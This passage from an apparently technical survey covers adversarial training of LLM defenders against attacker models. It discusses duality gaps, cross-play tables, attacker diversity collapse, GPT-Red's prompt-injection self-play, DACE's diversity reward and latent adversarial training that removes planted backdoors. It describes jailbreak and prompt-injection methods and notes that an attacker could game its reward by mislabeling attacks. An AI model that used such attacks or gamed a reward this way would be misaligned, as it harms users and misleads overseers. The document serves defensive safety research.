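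A further difference is the penalty that ties each player to its starting model. AdvGame subtracts an amount from each player's reward that grows as the player drifts away from the original. In the θψ game a pull of this kind, with small enough steps, turns the orbit into an inward spiral. But the point where the players settle now depends on where they started. For a tabular defender, the best policy is

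new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the pull. An unsafe answer that the original model might have given never quite disappears. Suppose the original model was equally likely to give a safe answer and an unsafe one, and the safe answer earns one more point of reward. With β = 0.1, the value AdvGame uses, the unsafe answer remains about once in 22,000 tries. With β = 1 it remains 27% of the time. A strong pull can make a run very stable while preserving the behaviour that the team wanted to remove.

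Some recent theory concerns "last-iterate" convergence, in which the final model, rather than an average over the whole run, approaches equilibrium. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves it for a game in which two policies compete to give the answers that people prefer. The policies use "optimistic" updates, which predict the opponent's next move from its latest one. After an initial phase, the latest policies approach the original equilibrium at an exponential rate, with no pull towards a starting model.

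The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every possible answer some probability. This requirement fits safety poorly, because the defender should give harmful answers no probability. So the result is encouraging about the method, but it doesn't show that a safety team's last checkpoint is sound.

### What averaging did for AdvGame

AdvGame's averaging comes from an earlier algorithm, Nash mirror descent, whose last iterate is proven to converge in the tabular case. That algorithm samples from a particular mixture of the current and original models, which is impractical for large language models, so Paulus and colleagues use an exponential average of the weights instead. The proof doesn't cover this substitute, and the evidence for it is experimental.

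The main version of AdvGame uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs by making the preferred one more likely. The averaged attacker and defender generate these pairs. The table below shows the results on Qwen2.5-7B when Paulus and colleagues removed the averaging, and when they added it to a version trained with GRPO. The first three columns are attack success rates, and all figures are percentages.

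| Training | HarmBench ↓ | WildJailbreak ↓ | DAN ↓ | Arena-Hard ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, with averaging | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| DPO, no averaging | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, no averaging | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 | 51.5 |
| GRPO, with averaging | 33.6 | 55.6 | 63.7 | 56.4 |

With DPO, attack success on WildJailbreak was nearly six times as high without averaging, while the score for open-ended answers barely changed, so a team that tracked only general quality would have missed the increase. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model trained on its own latest outputs overfits to recent changes. Their algorithm also returns the averaged models at the end, so some of the benefit may come from using an averaged final model rather than from steadier training.

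Weight averaging did harm with GRPO, probably because GRPO is designed to learn from the current model's outputs, whereas DPO can use outputs from an older one. A team should therefore test weight averaging with each training method.

The GRPO version was also unstable. Its reward fluctuated widely, and the defender's validation score declined. But *Learning to Attack and Defend* trained competitive defenders with GRPO, using its graded rewards and its head start for the attacker. That suggests the instability came from AdvGame's recipe, and Paulus and colleagues say that better tuning and reward design might fix it.

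These figures don't show whether the unaveraged players were cycling, because they come from fixed sets of attacks. Detecting a cycle requires comparing players from different points in the run.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed measuring how much the two players could still gain by changing strategy, a quantity called the duality gap. For an attacker A and a defender D, with attack success as the payoff, it is

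gap(A, D) = success of the best possible attacker against D − success of A against the best possible defender

The gap is never negative, and it is zero only at equilibrium. In the θψ game, if each player can choose any number from −2 to 2, the gap is 2|θ| + 2|ψ|. On the orbit described above, it stays between 2 and about 2.9, even though the average payoff is almost zero.

To estimate the gap, Grnarova and colleagues freeze one player, train a copy of its opponent against it for a fixed number of steps, then swap the roles and repeat. They use separate data for the original training, finding the worst opponent and measuring the gap. In one test on data with eight clusters arranged in a ring, a stable run covered all eight and ended with a gap of 0.04, while an unstable run covered two and ended with a gap of 13. When a generator settled permanently on a single kind of image, the gap was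 flat but well above zero, so both the level and the trend matter.

Finding the best opponents for neural networks is NP-hard, so a limited search gives only a lower bound on the gap. Similarly, a measured attack success rate is only a lower bound on the true rate.

Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, describe a worse problem, in which the copied opponent starts where its gradient is zero and never moves, so the estimate is zero even when a much better strategy exists. A stalled attacker is in this position, so a team that resumes the attacker's training to check the defender may find no new attacks and conclude that the game has converged. Sidheekh and colleagues add a small random change to the copied opponent's weights before the search, which usually lets it escape that point. For language models, a team could also restart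 the search from an earlier attacker or an untrained one.

The second term of the gap measures how good the attacker is. The first term is the defender's worst-case attack success rate, so it is the one that matters to a team that only wants to release the defender.

### Playing every attacker against every defender

Grnarova and colleagues also tried an estimate that takes less compute. They saved copies of both players during training and picked the worst opponent from this collection. Sidheekh and colleagues rightly object that the worst opponent may never have appeared during the run, so the estimate can't be used to certify a model. But it is very good for detecting a cycle, and it needs no further training.

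Suppose a team saves the attacker and the defender at three points in a run and plays all nine pairings. These invented attack success rates show what it might find:

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | 10% | 55% | 20% |
| Defender 2 | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Defender 3 | 60% | 20% | 10% |

The training chart shows only the diagonal, where each defender faces the attacker from the same point in training and loses 10% of the time. Yet the last defender loses to the first attacker 60% of the time. Each new attacker beat the previous defender, and each new defender learned to stop that attacker, but by the end the defender could no longer resist the first attacks as well. The highest loss rate in each defender's row was 55%, then 50%, then 60%, so training produced no lasting gain.

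The same table gives an estimate of the duality gap. For the final pair, the best saved attacker succeeds 60% of the time against Defender 3, and Attacker 3 succeeds 10% of the time against the best saved defender. The estimated gap is the difference, 50 percentage points. It is 45 points for the first pair and 40 for the second.

Other runs could have the same diagonal for different reasons. In a healthy run, the numbers below the diagonal stay low because later defenders still resist earlier attackers. The numbers above it rise because later attackers beat earlier defenders. In a stalled run, the numbers above the diagonal stay at about 10% because the later attackers are no better than the first.

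The comparison is fair only if every pairing uses the same goals, the same number of attempts and the same judge. With 100 goals and one attempt at each, a measured rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points. That is enough to detect a jump to 60%, but detecting small differences requires more goals. Each defender should also answer the same set of benign prompts, to show whether a row of low rates simply reflects blanket refusal. It is best to save checkpoints at irregular intervals. In the θψ game, checkpoints saved every 63 steps would record the players at almost the same spot each time and miss the cycle.

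*DACE* measures forgetting in a related way. It collects the attacks that succeeded at an earlier step, replays them against the current defender and calculates the average change in their success rates. If a team counts each attack as 100% successful at the earlier step because it worked once, the measure can never detect forgetting, since no rate can rise above 100%. The team has to replay the attacks several times against the old defender as well. Even then, the collection leaves out attacks that the old defender resisted and the new one might not. Running the old attacker again, as in the table above, covers those too.

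Success rates in co-training can also give a false alarm by rising while the defender improves. *CHASE* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender for three rounds, and the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 62% to 76%. But on five kinds of attack held out from training, the average harmfulness score of the defender's answers fell from 0.272 to 0.162 to 0.115. More of the attacker's attempts succeeded, but the average convincingness of the successful ones fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. Co-training can therefore make steady progress without cycling, and a cross-play table should record how harmful the answers are as well as how often attacks succeed.

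If the table shows forgetting, the obvious response is to keep old attacks in the training data. DACE stores successful attacks and mixes them with new ones when it trains the defender. It estimates how dangerous each stored attack still is by counting the attack's successes and failures, and it shrinks these counts every round so that recent results matter more. It usually replays the attacks that seem most dangerous, but sometimes rechecks those with uncertain estimates.

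The pool can also lose attacks that still work. DACE drops an attack once its estimated success rate falls below 45% and its counts add up to more than two. Under the default settings, if each replay counts as one trial, a new attack is dropped after two refusals in a row. An attack that still works 30% of the time would have a 49% chance of failing twice in a row and being dropped. A team using such a pool should therefore save old attackers separately and keep testing against them.

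## Keeping the attacker from narrowing

An attacker that neither stalls nor cycles can still narrow. It keeps succeeding, often more than before, but with fewer kinds of attack.

### How a reward for success narrows the attacker

Many attackers learn by GRPO, which favours attacks that beat their group's average. The strength of the push on attack i is its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

Here r_i is the attack's reward (1 for a success and 0 for a failure), r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation.

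Suppose 4 of 16 attacks succeed. The average is 0.25 and σ is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. These numbers would be the same whether the four successes were versions of one role-play or four unrelated ideas, because the formula doesn't account for how the attacks differ.

Small differences in success then compound. For example, an attacker might start by splitting its attempts evenly between style A, which works 35% of the time, and style B, which works 25% of the time. If each update multiplies each style's share by exp(its success rate) and rescales the shares to add up to one, A's share reaches 92% after 24 updates. The overall success rate rises only from 30% to 34%, and the attacker almost stops using style B, even though it still works 25% of the time.

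The effect of each update also changes as the attacker improves. If only one attack in 16 succeeds, its advantage is +3.87, so one lucky attack can shape the whole update. If 12 succeed, each success has an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73, so the update mainly makes the failed attacks less likely.

### Two studies of attacker diversity

Two studies from November 2026 followed the narrowing step by step. The first, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), aimed to reproduce a loss of diversity reported in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours, a classifier judged the defender's answers, and the attacker was rewarded only for success. After every second attacker update, the defender was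 trained with DPO to prefer a short refusal over the harmful answer it had given, and a normal answer over a refusal on harmless prompts. Each run had 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates.

To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 behaviours outside the training set. An encoder turned each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. For each behaviour b, let d_b be the average cosine distance between pairs of attacks. Attack diversity retention compares the current attacker with the untrained one:

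retention = Σ d_b(now) / Σ d_b(untrained)

A retention of 1 means the attacks for a given behaviour are as spread out as they were before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that spread.

Three runs with different random seeds ended with retention of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Over the same period, the share of behaviours for which the first attack succeeded against the original defender rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. Retention fell late in training. It had risen to 1.41 after the first update in one run and to 1.66 after the second in another, so an early check would have suggested that training was broadening the attacker. Tava stopped the runs after seeing that retention had fallen below 0.75 in all three, which makes the final confidence intervals somewhat optimistic.

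That study had no comparison run, so it couldn't show whether the changing defender caused the loss. The second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared three arms, each run once from the same seed. One arm repeated the co-training, one kept the defender frozen, and one halved the attacker's learning rate while still updating the defender. The success figures below are the share of all attacks on the 26 test behaviours that succeeded, again measured against the original defender.

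| Arm | Retention, iteration 12 | Retention, iteration 24 | Success, iteration 12 | Success, iteration 24 | First iteration with retention below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50.0% | 83.7% | 16 |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61.1% | 67.3% | 10 |
| Half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16.3% | 53.4% | 19 |

In this setup, updating the defender delayed the attacker's narrowing by about six iterations but didn't prevent it. Co-training seemed to protect diversity very well halfway through, but by the end the co-trained attacker had narrowed about as much as the one that faced a frozen defender.

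The size of the delay is uncertain because each arm had only one run. The co-trained and frozen arms had identical settings until the first defender update, yet their retention differed by 0.16 by then. The frozen arm had also made some very large early updates, which may have made it narrow sooner. The three runs from the first study had retention of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at iteration 12, so the co-trained arm's 0.891 looks unusually high for a co-trained attacker. But the frozen arm's 0.496 is well below all three, so a delay of some size is likely.

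Retention at iteration 12 overstates the benefit of the lower learning rate, because the attacker in that arm kept its diversity partly by learning so little. When Tava compared checkpoints at which 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, average retention was 0.75 with the lower learning rate, 0.93 with co-training and 0.68 with a frozen defender. Each average covers at most four checkpoints. Teams should compare attackers at equal success rates as well as equal numbers of updates, or slow learning will look like preserved diversity.

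### Tracing the narrowing to the reward

Tava also recorded every attack, its outcome and its advantage, to find out where in the loop the narrowing began. In all 72 attacker updates of the first study, including the first, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole. Over iterations 2 to 12, an attack succeeded about 13 or 14 percentage points more often if its closest match from the previous iteration had succeeded. This difference was about the same in all three arms, including the one with a frozen defender, so it doesn't depend on the defender changing.

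These findings fit how advantages are calculated. Attacks that earn more reward are reinforced, so the next batch contains more of them. Groups with a single success can't fully explain the narrowing. In the first study's runs, they supplied between 45% and 66% of the positive advantage over the first three updates but less than 8% over the last three, and the narrowing continued.

The training included a penalty for drifting from the original model, but its weight, β, was only 0.005. In the idealised tabular case, the best policy multiplies each attack's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward / β). If one attack succeeds 10 percentage points more often than another, its probability relative to the other would grow by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. The penalty can slow the narrowing, but a fully optimised attacker would still end up with very little variety.

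Tava never changed the reward, so its evidence that the reward causes the narrowing is only correlational. A direct test would add a diversity reward to one arm and change nothing else. The source of the advantage is also unknown. Some attacks may exploit a weakness in the defender, and others may produce answers that the classifier is prone to mislabel as harmful.

### Readouts that looked healthy

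The defender's training metrics did not reveal the problem. In the co-trained arm, its pair accuracy was 1.00 at every update from the eighth round onwards, and its loss fell from 0.616 in the first round to between 0.02 and 0.06 in the last two. Yet over the last four iterations, between 57% and 65% of the attacker's training attacks succeeded against the current defender, compared with between 51% and 67% in the arm where the defender never trained.

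Pair accuracy measures something much narrower than safety. Each pair built from an attack compares a refusal with one harmful answer, and it counts as correct if training has made the refusal more likely relative to that answer than it was in the original model. A defender can pass by making that one answer less likely while still giving other harmful answers to the same prompt. These pairs also come only from attacks that have already succeeded, so they don't cover the next batch of attacks, and the remaining pairs cover only harmless prompts. Tava's defender had only about 12 optimiser steps per update. Heavier training might have stopped more attacks, but pair accuracy would have looked perfect either way.

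Two other figures were equally unhelpful. Over-refusal barely changed, since the defender refused at most one more of 56 harmless prompts than the original model did. By iteration 24, every arm succeeded on every test behaviour at least once in eight tries, so success rate measured this way could no longer distinguish between attackers.

Even a direct measure of diversity failed to detect the change. Tava broke each attack into overlapping three-word sequences and compared pairs of attacks by Jaccard distance, which is one minus the share of sequences that two texts have in common. The average distance was 0.95 at the first iteration and stayed between 0.98 and 1.04 times that value in every arm. Two attacks can follow the same template but share hardly any three-word sequences, so the distance starts near its maximum of 1 and can stay there even when the attacks become less diverse.

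The narrowing did show up in a much simpler count, the share of attacks that start with the most common four-word opening. In the co-trained arm, this share was 7% to 16% over iterations 7 to 11 and 83% to 88% over iterations 21 to 24. The check needs no extra model, and a team can run it on every batch. It would miss an attacker that reuses one idea behind many different openings, so a low share doesn't rule out narrowing.

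The same record shows how the dominant opening took over. Between iterations 9 and 14, attacks with the opening had a positive average advantage. Later their average was near zero, while attacks without the opening averaged between −0.12 and −0.18. Advantages within a group add up to zero, so once one pattern fills most of the group, its average must be close to zero, while the average for the rare alternatives can be much further from it. A team that looked only at the dominant pattern late in training would see almost no pressure towards it.

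### Correcting for attack length

Embedding distance has a flaw too, because longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. In Tava's first study, the shortest third of pairs had an average distance of between 0.239 and 0.261 before training, while the longest third averaged only 0.196 to 0.208. Attackers often write longer attacks as they improve. In the second study, the average length rose from 221 characters to 311 in the co-trained arm, 418 in the frozen arm and 367 in the arm with the lower learning rate. Retention could therefore fall even if the attacker still used every strategy it started with.

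Suppose short pairs always have a distance of 0.25 and long pairs 0.20. An untrained attacker that writes equal numbers of each has an average distance of 0.225. If training makes it write only long attacks, the average drops to 0.20 and retention to 0.89, even though the attacks are as varied as before for their length.

The correction is to compare like with like. Tava sorted pairs of attacks into length bands, averaged the distances within each band, and combined the bands using fixed weights:

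length-matched retention = Σ w_k d_k(now) / Σ w_k d_k(untrained)

Here d_k is the average distance in band k, and w_k is the untrained attacker's share of pairs in that band. The sums run over bands that contain enough pairs from both attackers. In the example above, only the long band qualifies, so the corrected figure is 0.20 / 0.20 = 1.

At iteration 24, correcting for length raised retention from 0.552 to 0.68 in the co-trained arm, from 0.519 to 0.57 in the frozen arm and from 0.705 to 0.84 in the arm with the lower learning rate. Length therefore accounts for roughly half of the apparent loss in the lower-learning-rate arm, but much less in the frozen arm. The correction is rough because most of the trained attackers' pairs fall into the longest band, which has no upper limit. It would be safer to set the bands after seeing how long the trained attacks are, or to cut all attacks to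 the same length before embedding them.

### Why Self-RedTeam's attacker stayed diverse

Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles, appears to contradict these results. Liu and colleagues compared its attacker with one that trained alone against a fixed defender. They took about 250 attacks from each near the end of training and had GPT-4o assign every attack to one of 35 known jailbreak tactics. The attacker that trained alone used one tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed context, for 86.3% of its attacks. The self-play attacker used its most common tactic for 29.8%.

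A useful way to summarise such a distribution is the effective number of strategies. If p_k is the share of attacks that use tactic k, then

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

effective number = 2^H

H is the Shannon entropy. An attacker that uses five tactics equally often has an effective number of 5, and one that uses a single tactic has 1. Rare tactics add very little to this number. It was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the attacker that trained alone.

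This comparison shows that self-play kept more variety than attacker-only training did, as Tava also found at iteration 12. It doesn't show whether self-play lost any variety, because Liu and colleagues give no tactic counts for the untrained attacker. They do report that attacks from a self-play attacker were slightly more spread out than those from its untrained base model (0.866 against 0.832 on an embedding measure). Tava's attackers ended up clearly less spread out than at the start, so the two results still differ.

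Run length could explain part of the difference in results. Liu and colleagues stopped after 200 training steps at a low learning rate, while each of Tava's runs in the first study took roughly 1,500 steps. If the second study had stopped at iteration 12, its results would have suggested that co-training preserves diversity. Because the two training methods are too different to compare step for step, only a longer Self-RedTeam run could settle whether run length matters.

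There is better evidence that hidden reasoning keeps attacks varied. Self-RedTeam's attacker uses hidden reasoning before it writes an attack, while Tava's writes the attack directly. When Liu and colleagues removed the hidden reasoning from self-play, the attacks became the least diverse of all the versions they compared, including the attacker trained alone, so co-training was evidently not enough by itself to keep them varied. Hidden reasoning may help because it lets the attacker adapt its plan to each request instead of starting from a habitual opening, though nobody has tested this directly.

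Shared weights may also matter, because the defender's updates keep disrupting patterns the attacker has learned. The attacker that trained alone had neither shared weights nor a changing opponent, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The reward differs as well, since Self-RedTeam also has its attacker disguise harmless requests and rewards it for preserving their intent. Self-RedTeam compares attacks across a whole batch, whereas Tava's method compares 16 attempts at the same goal with one another.

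Finally, Tava compared attacks on the same behaviour, while Liu and colleagues compared attacks written from many different seed prompts. An attacker that always answers a given seed in the same way could therefore look narrow on Tava's measure and varied on theirs. This can't be the whole explanation, because Tava's co-trained attacker also became more repetitive across behaviours, with the average distance between them falling from 0.232 to 0.136.

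Labels also tend to show less narrowing than embeddings. Applying the effective-number formula to the strategy families in Tava's first study gives 3.8 for successful attacks in the first three iterations and 3.0 in the last three, a fall of about a fifth. The embedding spread of the training attacks fell by about a third. In one run, the mix of families became more balanced while attacks within each family grew more alike. A team should therefore track both label-based and embedding-based measures, since each can miss a loss of diversity that the other detects.

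### GPT-Red: many defenders at once

OpenAI's GPT-Red, published in July 2026, approaches the problem by varying the opponent. It mainly learns prompt injection, which means planting text that makes a model disobey its legitimate instructions. The text might sit in a user's message or in outside material such as a web page, an email or a file. Wallace and colleagues describe the following training loop:

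1. The system picks a task, a defender, a place to insert the attack and a harmful goal, such as leaking private data.
2. GPT-Red drafts attacks and tries them on the defender. It can see how the defender responded, often with the probabilities of the defender's words and feedback from a judge, and can revise the attack before submitting a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, which then earn nothing.
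4. The system inserts the final attack and lets the defender continue its task.
5. The outcome sets both models' rewards, and both models update.

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5. The tasks covered web browsing, email and calendar tools, programming, computer use through screenshots, and some ordinary jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues call this training the largest published reinforcement learning run for safety.

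The remedy for the mode collapse in early single-defender runs was to include many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack. This changes which strategies earn the most reward. Suppose there are three defenders, and a general attack works on each of them half the time. Each defender also has a specific weakness, and an attack that exploits it works 90% of the time on that defender but only 5% of the time on the other two. An attacker that can't tell which defender it faces does best with the general attack, because a specialised one works only 33% of the time on average. If the attacker can test the defender first, it can find the right weakness and succeed 90% of the time.

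So the trial queries in step 2 are probably essential to the remedy. If the attacker writes a single prompt without trial queries, adding defenders might only teach it the attack that works on most of them.

To show the effect, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks it found for each against the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which the researchers take as a sign that the attacker had learned to tailor its approach. This is suggestive, but an attacker that had learned only one attack per defender would produce the same result, and so would attacks that depend on accidental details of a model's behaviour. Wallace and colleagues don't report how severe the collapse was with one defender or how much diversity the larger group restored. A count of effective strategies with one, three and nine defenders would make the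 case much stronger.

They also tested attackers from different points in a self-play run against earlier and later defenders, using a cross-play table, which can reveal cycling. Later attackers did better against nearly all of the defender checkpoints, so the attacker was gaining new skills without losing old ones. During the run, its success rate dipped when the defender learned to stop an attack and recovered when the attacker found another. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others, and was more prone to collapse. This agrees with Tava's early results and with those of Liu and colleagues.

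Self-play also helped the defenders, which improved faster and ended up more resistant to prompt injections held out from training than defenders trained against a frozen attacker, even one that could make trial queries. GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted prompt injections better than its predecessors.

### DACE: paying for unused strategies

*DACE* adds diversity directly to the reward. It divides attacks into a grid of 120 cells, which combine 12 risk categories, such as privacy or non-violent crime, with 10 styles, such as slang, role play or appeals to authority. The attacker names its category and style before writing each attack, and an archive counts the successful attacks in each cell.

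An attack earns a bonus for making the archive more even. If H is the archive's entropy, the bonus is

bonus = max(0, entropy gained by adding this attack / largest gain available from any cell)

In a grid of four cells holding 70, 20, 9 and 1 archived attacks, a new attack earns a bonus of 1 in the cell with 1 attack, about 0.45 in the cell with 9, 0.22 in the cell with 20, and nothing in the cell with 70. The bonus is the raw gain divided by the largest available gain. Without this division, it would shrink as the archive grew, because one attack changes a large archive very little. Failed attacks still earn half the bonus, which rewards the attacker for continuing to try styles that don't yet work.

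*DACE* extends MAGIC, a sequential game by Wen and colleagues. Over the last 15 training steps, *DACE*'s attacker used 88.3% of the grid, compared with 45.8% for MAGIC's. Their average embedding similarity was almost identical, at 0.326 for *DACE* and 0.331 for MAGIC. *DACE* interprets the similar scores, despite the difference in grid use, as a sign that surface measures can hide a collapse in strategy.

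But coverage exaggerates *DACE*'s advantage, because a single attack is enough to fill a cell. *DACE* covers 106 cells and MAGIC covers 55, but converting the reported entropies into effective numbers gives about 32 and 29. *DACE*'s attacker rarely used most of the extra cells it reached. The final archive of attacks, which the defender replays, is far more even, with an effective number of about 74. Some of the spread also comes from the requests the attacker receives, because risk category describes an attack's goal more than its method.

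Coverage fell to 34.7% when *DACE* trained without the bonus. With the bonus but without the replay of old attacks, coverage was 99.1%. However, early attacks then succeeded 3.4 times as often as they did against the full system, so a varied attacker doesn't stop the defender from forgetting earlier attacks.

Since the attacker labels its own attacks, it could earn the bonus by writing its usual attack and labeling it with an unused cell. *DACE* guards against this by first training the attacker on examples whose labels match their attacks, and by auditing the labels afterwards. A separate classifier that relabels a sample during training would catch the problem sooner.

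With both the bonus and the replay, *DACE*'s defender on Qwen2.5-7B had an attack success rate of 6.8% on WildJailbreak, down from 19.8% with MAGIC, and compliance with the benchmark's benign prompts rose from 96.8% to 99.4%. The gain was much smaller outside the grid, which describes only single prompts. An attacker that spread its request over several turns and could try ten strategies per goal still broke *DACE*'s defender on 79.1% of goals, compared with 85.4% for MAGIC's.

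In its most useful test, *DACE* ran each attacker on 600 harmful requests against four models not used in training and against MAGIC's own defender. The figures are attack success rates.

| Attacker | Average over four unseen models | MAGIC's defender |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5% | 10.5% |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 43.9% | 7.7% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 14.3% | 3.8% |
| *DACE*, step 150 | 63.5% | 15.0% |
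| *DACE*, step 300 | 67.7% | 16.3% |

By step 300, MAGIC's attacker was weaker than the model it had started from. Testing MAGIC's defender with only its own final attacker would have given a success rate of 3.8%, although an untrained attacker could reach 10.5% and *DACE*'s 16.3%. Narrowing may not be the only reason for the decline, but the test detects a failing attacker whatever the cause. It requires only the latest attacker, the untrained one and a few unrelated models. If the trained attacker does worse than the untrained one, its low success rate in training isn't evidence that the defender is safe.

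## Choosing the place and strength of perturbations inside the model

An adversary that perturbs hidden activations writes no text and restarts its search on every training example, so it can't drift towards reusing the same opening, as an attacker that writes prompts can. The developer limits it by choosing which layers it may perturb, how far it may move the activations and how long it may search. If these limits are too tight, the adversary misses weaknesses and the training loss falls anyway. If they are too loose, the model may meet the objective by refusing harmless requests.

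### One round of latent adversarial training

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network at one layer. The first part, f, turns a prompt x into activations f(x), and the second part, g, turns those activations into an output. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. Run the prompt through f and record the activations.
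2. Add a perturbation δ and compute how the loss on the desired answer y changes as δ changes.
3. Move δ a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If δ is now longer than a limit ε, shrink it back to length ε. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Hold δ fixed and update the weights so that the model gives the desired answer despite the perturbation.

Steps 2 and 3 are called projected gradient descent, and Mądry and colleagues used the same search on pixels. With η as the step size and ∇L as the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, one step is

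δ ← P(δ + η ∇L / ‖∇L‖), where P(δ) = δ × min(1, ε / ‖δ‖)

The whole objective is

min over θ of Σ_i [ max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x_i) + δ_i), y_i) ]

This form is untargeted, because the adversary only has to make the right answer less likely. Any wrong answer will do, including gibberish. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give the adversary a target instead, a specific harmful answer ỹ that it tries to make likely:

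δ_i* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that minimises L(g(f(x_i) + δ), ỹ_i)

min over θ of Σ_i L(g(f(x_i) + δ_i*), y_i)

The two players now optimise different losses, so the objective is no longer strictly min-max. A low training loss means the model resists perturbations aimed at the chosen harmful answers, but perturbations aimed at other answers may still work.

Casper and colleagues perturb activations because hidden layers represent concepts more compactly than text does, so a small change there may trigger a failure for which nobody has found a prompt. They don't expect real attackers to change activations directly. Many perturbed activations match no real prompt, which widens the defence but also means training the model to handle states that may never occur.

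The limit ε is hard to interpret. Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose it, and both groups settled on values by trying many. The relative size of the perturbation it allows can also change during training. Suppose the activations at the chosen layer have a length of 50 and ε is 5, so the adversary can move them by 10%. If training lets the activations grow to a length of 200, the adversary can move them by only 2.5%. Transformers usually rescale activations before using them, so the larger activations can carry the same information while the perturbation has less effect. The loss would then fall without any gain in robustness. A team can guard against this by logging the length of the activations and setting ε as a fraction of it.

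The choice of layer also matters. Casper and colleagues got their best results by perturbing the fourth of 32 layers in Llama-2-7B. Sheshadri and colleagues usually did better with four layers spaced through the network, each with its own limit on perturbation size, and they perturbed only the prompt positions.

The untargeted method worked best on images. Casper and colleagues tested an image classifier with 18 kinds of attack they had kept out of training. They measured the area under the curve of robustness against ordinary accuracy, and latent training improved it by 68% more than training on perturbed pixels did. On a text classifier, latent training's advantage over perturbing the input embeddings was only about 1%.

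With text generation, the training sometimes did harm. Casper and colleagues planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger word sets off, in Llama-2-7B-chat and then trained the model on clean text. Latent training removed the backdoors better than embedding perturbations did on one dataset, but worse on another. Under some settings and stopping times, the backdoors became more entrenched, whether the perturbations were latent, in the embeddings or purely random. The training loss couldn't have revealed the problem, because none of the clean examples contained a trigger.

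### What targeted perturbations achieved

Sheshadri and colleagues added targeted latent training to ordinary refusal training and tested the result with six attacks. The table shows the results for five of them on Llama-3-8B, as percentages. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. PAIR uses a language model to revise the attack prompt repeatedly, and GCG uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that breaks the defence. The many-shot attack, combined here with GCG, fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers.

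| Training | Direct request ↓ | PAIR ↓ | Prefilling ↓ | GCG ↓ | Many-shot ↓ | MMLU ↑ | Benign compliance ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal training | 0.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 63.9 | 100.0 |
| With embedding and latent perturbations | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 61.3 | 99.8 |

Refusal training alone stopped direct requests but made the PAIR attack more successful. Adding perturbations lowered the success rate of every kind of attack that still worked after refusal training. The last row combines perturbations of the input embeddings with perturbations of deeper layers, so it doesn't show how much perturbing the deeper layers helps by itself. On Llama-2-7B, the combined method matched or beat a defence trained on GCG attacks on all but one measure while needing over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

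Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with backdoors planted by other researchers and trained them with DPO, with and without latent perturbations, on examples that never contained the trigger. A separate reward model gave safer answers higher scores. When the prompt contained the trigger "SpyL4bb", one model's score rose from −6.95 to −1.27 with DPO alone and to 2.78 with perturbations added. For another backdoor, the score rose from −4.59 to only −4.34 with DPO alone and to about zero with perturbations. The adversary could reproduce a trigger's effect without access to the trigger because it had examples of the general kind of harmful answer, so a backdoor with an unfamiliar effect would be a harder test.

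In the third experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of potentially dangerous biology from a seven-billion-parameter model. The original model answered 62.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would score 25%. An existing method cut this to 37.4%, and latent perturbations cut it to 26.9%. They then retrained both models repeatedly on only two of the removed examples, and the scores rose to 63.0% for the existing method and 55.4% for latent perturbations. Perturbations made the knowledge somewhat harder to recover, but a score close to guessing was poor evidence that it had gone.

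All these models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that results depend on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation. Untargeted perturbations did about as well as targeted ones against some attacks and much worse against others. The trained Llama-3 model still complied with a simple prompt that asked about the history of Molotov cocktails and then how to make one. However, the judge may have made the models look weaker than they were. After checking by hand, the researchers estimated that in some cases most of the "successful" attacks were false alarms.

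### How a large perturbation turns into refusals

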